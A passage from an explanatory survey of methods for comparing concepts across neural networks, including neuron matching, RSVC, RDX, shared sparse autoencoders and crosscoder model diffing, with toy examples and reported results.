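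| Selection method | F1 score | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True language labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that the method selects. The matched neuron scores 0.98, nearly as good as the true labels, and the result is more convincing because the researchers chose the neuron using different text. The unmatched neuron often fired on PHP and other web-related code.

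However, the contrast between 0.98 and 0.09 comes from only one neuron of each kind. The researchers looked for the unmatched neuron only in the same layer as the matched one, so an equally selective unmatched neuron could exist elsewhere in the model. The experiment shows how selective a matched neuron can be, but the averages over many neurons are better evidence that matched neurons are usually more selective.

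### Where matching fails

A list of mutual nearest neighbours doesn't show how close the neighbours are. Two neurons can be each other's best match at a correlation of 0.2 if all the other candidates correlate even less. Controls with shuffled inputs estimate how many pairs arise by chance, but a pair can be well above chance and still have little in common. A minimum correlation excludes such pairs, although the results for GPT2-small show that the number of matches then depends heavily on the minimum.

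The procedure also ignores strong negative correlations. If another network had a neuron for cats instead of dogs, that neuron's activations on the four toy images would be exactly the opposite of a1's. The two neurons would carry the same information, but matching would rank them as the worst possible pair.

A high correlation can be misleading when two concepts occur together in the probe images. *Rosetta Neurons* describes a matched pair of neurons, one in StyleGAN-XL and one in a DINO-trained ResNet-50, that seemed to detect dogs' tongues. In one picture, both fired where the tongue would normally be, although it wasn't visible, so they may have learned to respond to the tongue's surroundings. Finding the same neuron in more networks doesn't rule this out, because all of them may have learned from pictures where the two occur together. Testing the neurons on pictures that contain only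 one of the two would show which one they respond to.

The most fundamental difficulty is that a concept may have no neuron of its own. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two networks in superposition may arrange the same features differently across their neurons, and that soft matching is sensitive to the arrangement. Rotation alone can cause this, as in B.

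If one network has a single neuron for a concept and the other spreads it evenly over k uncorrelated neurons, the single neuron's correlation with each of them is at most 1/√k. That limit is 0.71 for two neurons, 0.5 for four and 0.2 for 25. A concept spread evenly over five or more uncorrelated neurons would never pass the threshold of 0.5 in *Convergent Learning*, even if both networks represented it perfectly. Some of the 92% of fourth-layer neurons without a match may detect properties that the other network lacks, and others may correspond to combinations of its neurons, but correlations between single neurons can't distinguish the two cases.

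## Comparing concepts spread over many neurons

When a concept is spread over several neurons, we can describe its direction with a concept vector v, which has one weight for each neuron. An input's score for the concept is the dot product of v with the layer's activations on that input. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

In network B, the concept vector for "dog" is (1/√2, 1/√2).

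| Image | b1 | b2 | (b1 + b2)/√2 | a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on snow | √2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on grass | 0 | √2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat on snow | 0 | −√2 | −1 | −1 |
| Cat on grass | −√2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The score equals a1 on every image, so B contains A's "dog" concept even though neither of B's neurons encodes it alone. The vector (1/√2, −1/√2) recovers "snow" in the same way. No weighted sum of C's neurons recovers "snow", so concept vectors, unlike CKA, also show which concept C is missing.

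These vectors were easy to find because we knew what to look for. In a real layer, researchers use labelled examples or look for patterns in the activations.

### Concept vectors from labelled examples

When labeled images are available, the usual way to find a concept vector is to train a linear classifier on a layer's activations x for images that show the concept and images that don't. Training adjusts weights v and an offset b to make v · x + b positive for images with the concept and negative for the others. The weights v form the concept vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups.

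A classifier trained on B to separate dogs from cats finds the vector (1/√2, 1/√2) when it is given all four toy images. If its only examples are the dog on snow and the cat on grass, it finds (1, 0), which is the neuron b1. This vector separates the two training images but gives the dog on grass a score of 0, because the classifier has learned a mixture of the animal and the ground.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed the same thing with real images in *Probing the Probes*, using 148 kinds of object and a late layer of a ResNet-50. They trained each classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Average accuracy on new images was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then collected images that the classifiers had wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse that the "horse" classifier had labelled as horses, and trained a second set of classifiers to recognise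 these mistakes. Although the training examples for each new classifier did not include the original object, these classifiers still recognised the original objects with an average accuracy of 74%.

The two vectors for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for sinks and toilets. Some of this similarity comes from the procedure, because the first classifier selected the second one's examples. The accuracy of 74% is harder to explain this way, and it means that a classifier can be right most of the time by recognising things that tend to accompany an object.

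An object can also have more than one vector. The layer had far more activations than there were training images, so a perfect boundary existed for each of the 148 objects, and different training algorithms found different boundaries. If we compare two networks by training a "horse" vector in each on the same photographs, both vectors may respond to fields, and their scores will then agree because of the fields rather than the horses.

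### Concept vectors without labels

Matrix factorisation doesn't require anyone to name the concepts in advance. We choose a number of concepts k and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to the layer's representation X:

X ≈ UW

Each of the k rows of W is a concept vector. Each column of U holds one concept's coefficients, which measure how strongly the concept is present in each image. In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), neither U nor W may contain negative numbers, so concepts can add to one another but never cancel. This suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose activations are never negative. People interpret a concept by looking at the images where its coefficients are largest.

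Two networks with the same information can produce different lists of concepts. If we apply a ReLU to the toy networks and factorise each into two concepts, A gives "dog" and "snow", while B gives "dog on snow" and "dog on grass". The coefficients of A's "dog" correlate at only 0.58 with those of either concept in B. But the sum of B's two neurons is still √2 for both dogs and 0 for both cats, which matches A's "dog" perfectly, so comparing the lists would miss a concept that B's activations contain.

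### Three object detectors

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison across architectures in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, using both kinds of concept vector. They studied three object detectors, which are networks that locate and name the objects in a picture. The detectors were YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and their convolutional backbones, the parts that turn the picture into activations, were versions of DarkNet, VGG and MobileNetV3 respectively. All three detectors had been trained on COCO, a varied collection of everyday scenes. The researchers tested them on COCO pictures of people and on CelebA, a much more uniform collection of celebrities' faces.

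For the unlabelled comparison, they applied NMF at every position in a layer's activation maps to map where each concept occurs in a picture. They enlarged these maps, kept the areas above a threshold, and measured the overlap (IoU) between two networks' areas in the same picture. On CelebA, they found one layer in each detector whose five concepts (hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background) matched one to one across the detectors. On COCO, some concepts, such as "legs" and "head", had counterparts in all three networks, but others had none or made no sense to a human viewer.

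Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the poorer result to the greater diversity of COCO and recommend uniform test images. That is a reasonable explanation, although they also extracted ten concepts per layer from COCO and only five from CelebA. In uniform images, though, hair is nearly always above the neck, so areas for "hair" would overlap somewhat even between photographs of two different people. Measuring that overlap would show how much of the score comes from position alone. The one-to-one match is the best case, since the researchers searched for the most similar layers. In other layers, a concept could have several possible counterparts or none.

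For the labelled comparison, the researchers pasted image patches of a concept onto random noise and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to get a vector for the concept. They then computed the cosine similarity between that vector and the layer's activations for each of 200 COCO pictures. To measure how alike two layers were, they correlated the layers' lists of 200 scores and averaged the correlations over the concepts. The correlation tended to be highest for layers at a similar relative depth, so a layer halfway through SSD would most resemble one about halfway through YOLOv5.

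This result is based on only seven concepts, all parts of people. Three came from COCO (legs, head and torso) and four from CelebA (hair, upper face, lower face and neck). The patches for each concept came from YOLOv5, where NMF had already grouped them together. The test can therefore show that the other detectors also separate groups found in YOLOv5, but it can't reveal a concept that exists only in SSD or Faster R-CNN.

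MobileNetV3 didn't follow the pattern either. Its early and middle layers both resembled the same parts of the other networks, which Mikriukov and colleagues attribute to the design of its blocks. It is plausible that layers at similar depths resemble each other in ordinary convolutional networks, especially since Kornblith and colleagues found a related ordering with CKA. But seven concepts from one network are too few to show that this holds for concepts in general.

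### Predicting one network's concepts from another

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced RSVC, a method that extracts concepts from one network and tests how well the other network's activations predict them. This avoids matching two lists of concepts.

RSVC handles one class of object at a time. Each network contributes images that it assigns to the class, correctly or not. The researchers cut every image into 16 patches and enlarge them, because a patch is more likely than a whole photograph to show a single concept. For each network, they then take the activations in the last layer before the output and factorise them into ten concepts. They use NMF for ResNets. Vision transformers have negative activations, so for these they use a variant that allows negative numbers in the concept vectors but not in the coefficients.

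Next they compute both networks' coefficients on the combined set of patches. Let u be the list of coefficients for one concept in the first network, and let X₂ be the second network's activations on the same n patches. A regression finds the weights w, one for each neuron in the second network, that minimise

(1/n) ‖X₂w − u‖² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the weights to zero, and λ sets its strength (0.1 in the main experiments). The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients on patches from new images.

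B scores 1 on both of A's concepts, "dog" and "snow", while C scores 1 on "dog" and 0 on "snow". The penalty lowers both of B's weights for "dog" equally, from 0.71 to 0.66, so the correlation stays at 1. As with other directional measures, the scores can differ when we swap the networks.

Kondapaneni and colleagues also predict each network's coefficients from its own activations. These predictions are imperfect because the factorisation only approximates the activations, so their scores give a realistic ceiling for the scores between networks. To measure a concept's importance, the researchers gradually raise the coefficients from zero to their actual values and average how strongly the class output responds to that concept along the way.

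The patches with the largest coefficients don't show why a score is low. The regression penalises large errors most, so it may predict those patches well and the rest poorly. RSVC therefore also displays the patches for which the second network's prediction is much too high or much too low.

### A pink square and a barbell

For the first test, the researchers planted a concept by adding small pink squares at random places in pictures from NABirds, a collection of bird photographs. They then trained two ResNet-18s. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, a kind of duck, so it helped to identify them. For the other, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it didn't help to identify any of them. Both networks reached an accuracy of about 34%.

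RSVC found a concept in the first network that responded to the square, and the second network's score for it was about 0. The second network scored highly on two other eider concepts, the black-and-white plumage and the water in the background. The check is convincing because the researchers knew the right answer in advance and the method found no general drop in similarity. It is also easy, since few natural concepts are as distinct as a pink square or as useless to one of the two networks.

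The main comparisons covered four pairs of networks.

| Pair | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 70.6% and 79.8% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | ImageNet | 79.8% and 81.3% |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | ImageNet | 81.3% and 85.8% |
| DINO and MAE | NABirds, after training without labels | 71.2% each |

ViT-S and ViT-L are a small and a large vision transformer, and DINO and MAE are transformers of the same size with different initial training. In all four pairs, most concepts had scores above about 0.6. The ResNets had more concepts with low scores, but many of these hardly affected the output. Every pair except DINO and MAE also had several concepts that were fairly important to one network but that the other predicted poorly.

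One concept in ResNet-50, for example, responds to hands and arms lifting a barbell. The prediction from ViT-S was too high for patches with weight plates and gym equipment and too low for patches with people. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that ViT-S doesn't represent hands lifting weights. ViT-S also had a concept, for strawberries mixed with other fruit, that ResNet-50 couldn't reproduce at all.

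The comparison shows that these two networks differ and that people can recognise the difference in the patches, but it doesn't establish that the transformer architecture explains the missing barbell concept. The models' names indicate that ViT-S was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, while ResNet-50 was trained only on ordinary ImageNet. The researchers also chose the example because it was easy to interpret, and didn't check whether a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start would have the concept.

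To compare many layers at once, they used a method that requires less computation and matches each concept to its most correlated counterpart. Similarity was highest in the early layers and fell with depth, then rose slightly near the output. The first 26 layers they examined in ResNet-50, about half of the total, were most similar to the first four of ViT-S's twelve blocks. Relative depth therefore seems to be only a rough guide to which layers correspond between a convolutional network and a transformer.

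### Other random starts and other training data

An appendix gives some idea of how large these differences are. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on NABirds with four variants of it:

- A network with a different random start had very similar concepts.
- A network trained without the 169 classes of waterbirds had slightly more dissimilar concepts.
- A network trained on both birds and cars had many more dissimilar concepts, in both directions.
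- A network trained on ImageNet before NABirds differed the most.

The second comparison is the most surprising because a small change in the scores came with a large loss of accuracy. After the researchers retrained its final layer on all the birds, the network trained without waterbirds was only 25% accurate, compared with 34% for the original. Perhaps a few missing concepts matter a great deal, or many small losses add up. The regression may also count traces of concepts that are too weak to help the network classify birds.

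In the third comparison, the network trained with cars had concepts for a Mustang's racing stripe and for features common to Mercedes cars. The network trained only on birds responded to cars of a particular colour, such as orange or yellow. This is as expected, but the researchers picked the clearest examples by hand and say the account is incomplete.

For the transformers, two versions of DINO fine-tuned on NABirds with different random seeds had an average similarity of 0.89, while DINO and MAE had an average of 0.80 with either seed. The pre-training method therefore made more difference than the seed. However, both versions of DINO started from the same pre-trained weights, so 0.89 probably overstates how similar two fully independent runs would be.

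### Containing a concept and using it

A high RSVC score shows that the second network contains a concept, but not that it uses the concept to produce its output. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between discovering concepts in a representation and estimating how much they contribute to the output.

Suppose we keep A's two neurons but replace its final layer with one that distinguishes snow from grass. The concept "snow" is then essential to A, and B's activations predict "snow" perfectly. But B's final layer reads only b1 + b2, so B never uses the difference between b1 and b2, which encodes the ground. We could remove "snow" from B without changing any of its answers.

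The sparsity penalty reduces overfitting. ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in the layer before its output, and some regressions had as few as 80 patches for training. Without a penalty, such a regression could fit almost any set of coefficients. The penalty and the test on new images together make it unlikely that a high score arises by chance. But if the second network had one neuron for snow that nothing else depended on, the regression would need only a single weight to predict the snow concept, which the penalty would allow. The penalty therefore can't distinguish a concept that the network uses from one that it merely contains.

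The penalty also makes the result depend on how a concept is spread over the neurons. If λ is 0.1 in the formula above, and activations and coefficients are standardised, a neuron gets no weight unless its correlation with the concept exceeds 0.05. The regression would therefore miss a concept spread evenly over 400 or more uncorrelated neurons. Real neurons are correlated, so the exact limit will differ, but a concept carried by a few neurons has an advantage over one carried by many. In the researchers' tests, a stronger penalty lowered the scores.

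The replacement test relates the scores to the first network's behaviour. Kondapaneni and colleagues replace the first network's coefficients for one concept with coefficients predicted from the second network's activations. They then multiply the coefficients by the concept vectors to rebuild the first network's activations, and pass these through its final layer. As a baseline, they repeat the test with coefficients predicted from the first network's own activations.

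For important concepts, larger drops in correlation went with larger changes in the output and more changes in the predicted class. For unimportant concepts, the output barely changed. A low score for an important concept therefore reflects a real difference, not just errors on patches that don't matter. But the test runs entirely in the first network. In the toy example, B's prediction of "snow" is perfect, so replacing the original coefficients with the predicted ones changes nothing, and B passes even though it doesn't use the concept.

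To find out whether the second network uses a concept, we would have to change that network, for example by removing the concept's direction from its activations and checking whether its answers change. In B, removing (1/√2, −1/√2) has no effect, while removing (1/√2, 1/√2) gives every image a "dog" score of 0. In a real network, the removal could also damage related concepts, so a change in the answers might not be due to the concept itself. No change would be clearer evidence that the network doesn't need the concept, at least for the images tested.

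The pink square suggests that the problem has limits. Half of the second network's training pictures contained the square, but the regression still couldn't detect it in the last layer. However, training had encouraged the network to discard the square, because it appeared equally often with every species. A property that is useless but harmless, such as the ground in B, may be more likely to remain.

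Factorisation causes a separate difficulty, because ten concepts don't describe every network equally well. The reconstruction error was 206 for ResNet-50, 927 for ViT-S and 1,651 for ViT-L. These numbers probably reflect the size of the activations as well as the quality of the fit, so we can't conclude that ten concepts describe ResNet-50 four times as well as ViT-S. But the comparison misses anything the factorisation leaves out of the first network. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reconstruction error may explain some of their results.

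The same-network baseline shows that, in some of the transformers, a few important concepts were hard to predict even from the network's own activations. For those concepts, a low score from another network is weak evidence of a difference between the networks. But the baseline can't account for concepts the factorisation missed. Raising the number of concepts from 10 to 20 reduced the error and added a disproportionate number of dissimilar concepts. The finding that most concepts score above 0.6 therefore depends partly on extracting only ten per class.

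Good prediction is also possible when two networks divide their activations into different concepts. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish between translation, in which one network's representation can be mapped to the other's through their concepts, and concept consistency, in which the concepts themselves match one to one. They prove that the two are equivalent if every network's concepts reconstruct its activations perfectly and no two sets of concept scores produce the same activations. In their experiments, where these conditions held only approximately, optimising for one didn't reliably produce the other. RSVC doesn't test for one-to-one matches, so B can get the maximum score for "dog" even when NMF splits its dogs into separate concepts according to the ground they stand on.

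### Searching for differences directly

The same group later developed RDX, which doesn't use concept vectors (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025, *Representational Difference Explanations*). In RDX, a concept is a small set of images that are close together in one network and further apart in the other.

For each image i, RDX ranks all the other images by their distance from it in each network. Let d₁(i, j) be the rank of image j in the first network and d₂(i, j) its rank in the second. The difference between the networks is

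G(i, j) = tanh(γ · (d₁(i, j) − d₂(i, j)) / min(d₁(i, j), d₂(i, j)))

A negative value means the two images are closer in the first network. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to changes among close neighbours. With γ at 0.1, a pair ranked 1st in the first network and 101st in the second has a difference of almost exactly −1. For a pair ranked 500th and 600th, the difference is −0.02. The tanh function keeps all values between −1 and 1.

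RDX then converts the differences into affinities, which are large for pairs that are close only in the first network, and uses them to cluster the images. It selects nine images from each cluster to show to a person. Repeating the procedure with the networks swapped gives the concepts specific to the second network.

RDX finds no difference between A and B, because rotation preserves all distances. It does find the missing concept when it compares A with C. The dog on snow and the cat on snow are near each other in A but at opposite ends of C, and the same is true of the two animals on grass. When the comparison is reversed, RDX pairs the dog on snow with the cat on grass, which have the same value of c2.

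One experiment shows why factorisation can miss such differences. The researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, then compared an early version (94% accurate) with the final one (98%). NMF produced almost identical sets of images for both. The clearest digits had the largest coefficients in both versions, but the versions differed on ambiguous digits, which had smaller coefficients. RDX picked out oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s that were close together in the early version but not in the final one.

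RDX also recovered differences that the researchers had created. One network gave each bird photograph 112 scores for properties such as the colour of the bird's back. When the researchers deleted the score for spotted wings, RDX showed that birds with and without spots were mixed together, while the factorisation they compared it with displayed unrelated kinds of bird. RDX also scored higher than all the older methods on a measure that counts how often two images in an explanation are closer in the expected network, but this comparison favours RDX because the measure is close to what RDX searches for. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn against optimising the measure and recommend checking the images as well.

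RDX stores a distance for every pair of images, which limits how many images it can handle, and the researchers have used it on about 5,000 at most. A gradual property such as roundness also doesn't fit well into sets of nine pictures, so RDX would split it into several concepts.

The researchers then compared ordinary pre-trained networks. Among photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white fur on their chins. Several groups specific to the older DINO seemed to depend on the setting, such as siamangs on grass or various primates behind fences. Simple classifiers trained on the two representations were almost equally accurate, at 92.1% for DINOv2 and 91.8% for DINO, so both representations contained nearly all the information needed to identify the animals, even though they grouped the photographs differently.

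Before comparing distances, RDX can apply a linear transformation that makes one representation as similar as possible to the other, as measured by CKA. This optional step helps to distinguish a missing concept from one that is less prominent. The researchers used it to compare how CLIP and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on wildlife photographs represent pictures of maple trees. Before the transformation, RDX found a group of maples in autumn colours that was specific to CLIP. After the transformation, RDX no longer found this group, which suggests that the fine-tuned network still contained the concept but represented it less prominently.

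Other differences remained after the transformation. Only the fine-tuned network had well-separated groups for the autumn leaves of red maples and the leaves of silver maples. But simple classifiers trained on either network's representation identified the species in these two groups reasonably well. A concept can therefore form a well-separated group in only one of two networks without making that network much better at the task.

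## Learning one set of concepts for several networks

When concepts are extracted from each network separately, concept 12 in one network may be unrelated to concept 12 in another. Every comparison therefore needs an extra step, such as the regression in RSVC, to relate the two lists of concepts. The alternative is to learn one list from several networks at once. Most work of this kind builds on sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying a single network.

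### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a few concepts out of many. Its encoder turns a vector of activations a into a code z, with one number per concept. Its decoder multiplies each concept vector dᵢ by its number in the code and adds up the results:

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The autoencoder usually has several times more concepts than there are neurons, so it can include concepts in superposition. Without some limit on the code, it could copy the activations. The TopK version keeps the K largest numbers in the code, sets the rest to zero, and minimises the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖². An older version instead adds an L1 penalty, λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, to the error, and every active concept increases this penalty.

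Suppose we train an autoencoder with four concepts on network A and let two of them be active per image. It could learn the concepts "dog", "cat", "snow" and "grass", or a separate concept for each image, such as "dog on snow". Both solutions rebuild the activations exactly, so they score equally well on the TopK objective. The L1 penalty is lower for the combined concepts. The activations for the dog on snow form a vector of length √2, so the penalty is √2 with one concept in that direction but 1 + 1 = 2 with "dog" and "snow".

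*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the activations, no objective based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### A code that several networks share

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the method to several networks. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, since layers differ in width and in their axes, but position 12 in the code refers to the same concept for all of them. At each training step, the procedure picks one network i at random and uses its code to rebuild the activations of every network j:

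L = Σⱼ ‖Xⱼ − Eᵢ(Xᵢ)Dⱼ‖

Here Xⱼ holds network j's activations on a batch of images, Eᵢ is the encoder of the chosen network, and the rows of Dⱼ are network j's concept vectors. The step then updates only the chosen network's encoder and decoder.

The vector for "dog" could be (1, 0) in network A and (1/√2, 1/√2) in network B. For the dog on snow, A's encoder sets "dog" and "snow" both to 1, and B's decoder uses this code to rebuild B's activations of (√2, 0) exactly. The separate decoders account for the rotation that prevented us from matching single neurons.

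After training, we can compare how often each concept is active in each network. If pᵢ is the share of a concept's activations that occur in network i, out of M networks, its firing entropy is

H = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log M

This score is 1 for a concept that is active equally often in all the networks and 0 for one that is active in only one. With three networks, a concept that is active equally often in two and never in the third scores 0.63. A concept can be active equally often in every network but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also compute the co-firing proportion, the share of a concept's activations in one network that coincide with activations in all the others.

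The decoders show how strongly each network uses a concept. Thasarathan and colleagues multiply a concept's average activation by its concept vector and call the squared length of the result the concept's energy. R² measures how much of one network's variance a code from another network explains. If the concepts are "dog", "cat", "snow" and "grass", a code from A explains all of B's variance but only half of C's, because no weighted sum of these concepts gives C's second neuron.

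### Three vision transformers

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a joint dictionary of 6,144 concepts on the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, using patches of ImageNet photographs. All three are vision transformers, so they differ more in training method than in architecture.

More than 1,000 concepts, about a sixth of the total, had a firing entropy near 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, close to the value for a concept that two of the three networks share. Few concepts scored below 0.2.

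The networks differed more in when a concept was active. For the 1,000 concepts with the most energy, about a third of the activations in SigLIP and ViT coincided with activations in both other networks, as did 27% of those in DINOv2. For the hundred or so most important concepts, 50% to 80% of activations coincided.

Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Across all concepts, the correlation between energy and the number of co-firings was 0.63, and it rose to 0.89 for concepts with at least 1,000 co-firings. But part of this correlation comes from how energy and co-firing are defined. A concept that is active on many patches has a higher average activation, which raises its energy, and more chances to co-fire.

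Some concepts were active in only one network. Some of those found only in DINOv2 followed lines towards a vanishing point, or responded to tilted views and the corners of boxes. One found only in SigLIP responded both to the shape of a star and to the printed word, which is plausible for a network trained on images with captions.

The researchers also generated a picture for each network that activated a shared concept as strongly as possible, to see what the concept represented in that network. For "brown grass", some of the pictures included birds. The same position in the code can therefore represent somewhat different properties in different networks.

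### Making networks use the same concepts

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) imposes more agreement among the networks. It adds up the encoders' scores for each concept across all the networks and selects the K concepts with the highest totals. Every network must use these K concepts, but each keeps its own scores for them, with negative scores set to zero. The training objective combines the errors in rebuilding each network's activations from its own code and from every other network's code.

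The main experiment used DINOv2 and the image and text encoders of CLIP, with a set of 8,192 concepts, 64 of them selected at a time. The inputs came from Open Images, a collection of labelled photographs with captions. To test whether a concept meant the same thing in two networks, the researchers took the 50 test images that activated it most in each network and compared how often each label occurred in the two sets. A score of 1 means the label counts were identical.

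| Method | Concepts active in all three encoders | Label similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| Shared selection only | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Rebuilding other networks only | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Neither | 85.7% | 0.17 |
| Universal Sparse Autoencoder | 45.3% | 0.22 |

The share of concepts active in all the encoders is almost meaningless on its own. It was 85.7% even when nothing tied the autoencoders together, because most positions in each code were in use, though the same position stood for different things in different networks. The label similarity is more informative, but shared selection also raises it. A concept can be active only on images where the combined score is high, so the candidates for the top 50 are largely the same for every network. A stricter test would compute each network's code without the others' scores.

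The comparison with Universal Sparse Autoencoders is also less decisive than it looks. In Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' version, that method explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's features when it reconstructed them from DINOv2's own code. Thasarathan and colleagues reported an R² of 0.77 for DINOv2 in their original setup, which used image patches rather than whole images. The method's settings may not have suited the whole-image features.

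### Crosscoders for language models

Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, developed a related method for language models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe a crosscoder, which computes a single code from the activations of all the networks together and then rebuilds each network with its own decoder. Its objective is

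L = Σₙ ‖aₙ − âₙ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ Σₙ ‖dᵢₙ‖

where n runs over the networks and dᵢₙ is the vector for concept i in network n. Since there is only one code, a concept can't be active in one network and inactive in another. Instead, we compare the lengths of its vectors. For two networks, the relative length ‖dᵢ₁‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖) is near 0.5 for a shared concept and near 0 or 1 for one that only one network uses.

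Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with the same layer of the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of a million concepts, 4,000 to 5,000 were specific to each model, so about 99% were shared. For a few thousand of the shared concepts, however, the two models' vectors had a very low or negative correlation. Most of the model-specific concepts were hard to interpret.

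They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The early layers of all three tended to share concepts, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the two larger ones. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary.

### Shared concepts that look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a vector of length zero even when both networks have the concept. Such a vector is therefore weaker evidence that a network lacks a concept than it seems.

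Shrinkage can make a crosscoder present a concept as missing from a model when it is only weaker there. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to a network's activations whenever it is active, and its value in the code is then 1. Training minimises (s − r)² + λr over the decoder length r, which gives r = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets decoder lengths of 0.75 and 0.

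The other is decoupling. The crosscoder can represent "dog" with one concept that both networks use, or with two concepts that are active on the same inputs, each used by one network. The reconstruction is the same either way, and so is the penalty, because z(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖) = z‖d₁‖ + z‖d₂‖, so the objective does not favor the shared concept.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a concept that seems exclusive to the chat model and find the factor β that scales its contribution to best fit the base model's activations. They divide this by the corresponding β for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept really is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell which error occurred, they apply the test separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part it leaves out. If the concept is in the leftover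 part, shrinkage has removed it, and if it is in the rebuilt part, other concepts have taken its place.

They applied the test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, in its base and chat versions. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 concepts that seemed specific to the chat model, but most failed the test. The researchers then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. This removes the direct pressure on vector lengths. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate "dog" concepts use up two of the kept activations where one would do. Almost none of the exclusive concepts from the BatchTopK crosscoder showed either error.

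BatchTopK is easy to use with any pair of networks. The test is harder to reuse because it places a vector from one model directly into the activation space of the other, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for networks with different architectures.

### Exclusive concepts that look shared

Joint training can also hide real differences. Suppose we train a dictionary of four concepts on A and C. The concepts "dog", "cat", "snow" and "grass" would leave half of C's variance unexplained, but "dog on snow", "dog on grass", "cat on snow" and "cat on grass" would reconstruct both networks' activations perfectly, so training will favour the second set. Each of these concepts is active on the same images in both networks, and every R² is 1, even though A has a neuron for snow and C doesn't. The difference shows only in the angles between the concept vectors. The vectors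 for "dog on snow" and "cat on snow" are perpendicular in A and opposite in C.

Large dictionaries have the same bias, because a concept that helps to reconstruct the activations of two networks reduces the error more than a concept that helps with one. The exclusive concepts that a crosscoder does find can also be hard to use. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that these concepts tend to be polysemantic and active on many inputs.

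*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each network. A concept reserved for one network has no encoder or decoder weights for the other, so there is no advantage in its being shared. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it marked as exclusive. It also did better than the method of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which reserves part of the dictionary for shared concepts.

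This study was also the first to use crosscoders on different architectures. It compared the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and those of GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. Each crosscoder learned from 100 million pairs of corresponding positions in web pages and chat conversations. Reserving the concepts did not worsen reconstruction, as R² was 0.817 for both versions.

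No list of true concepts exists for these models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether concepts were exclusive to one model by using a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's. They added a concept's vector to the first model's activations and the mapped vector to the second's, and another language model judged how similarly the two models' answers changed. The effects failed to transfer more often for the reserved concepts than for the ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive ones. A failure can mean that the second model lacks the concept or just that the linear map was poor.

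One of the reserved concepts in Qwen was agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made Qwen's answers more favourable to the party, but strengthening the mapped version in Llama had almost no effect. Llama had a concept for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS-20B had one that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not expected.

But most of the concepts marked as exclusive didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method mainly as a first screening. They also stress that an exclusive representation isn't the same as an exclusive concept. Llama can contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that makes its answers follow them. The method also doesn't estimate how much two architectures share, because the researchers chose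 the reserved fraction, 5% in the main experiments, before training.

### Different seeds, different concepts

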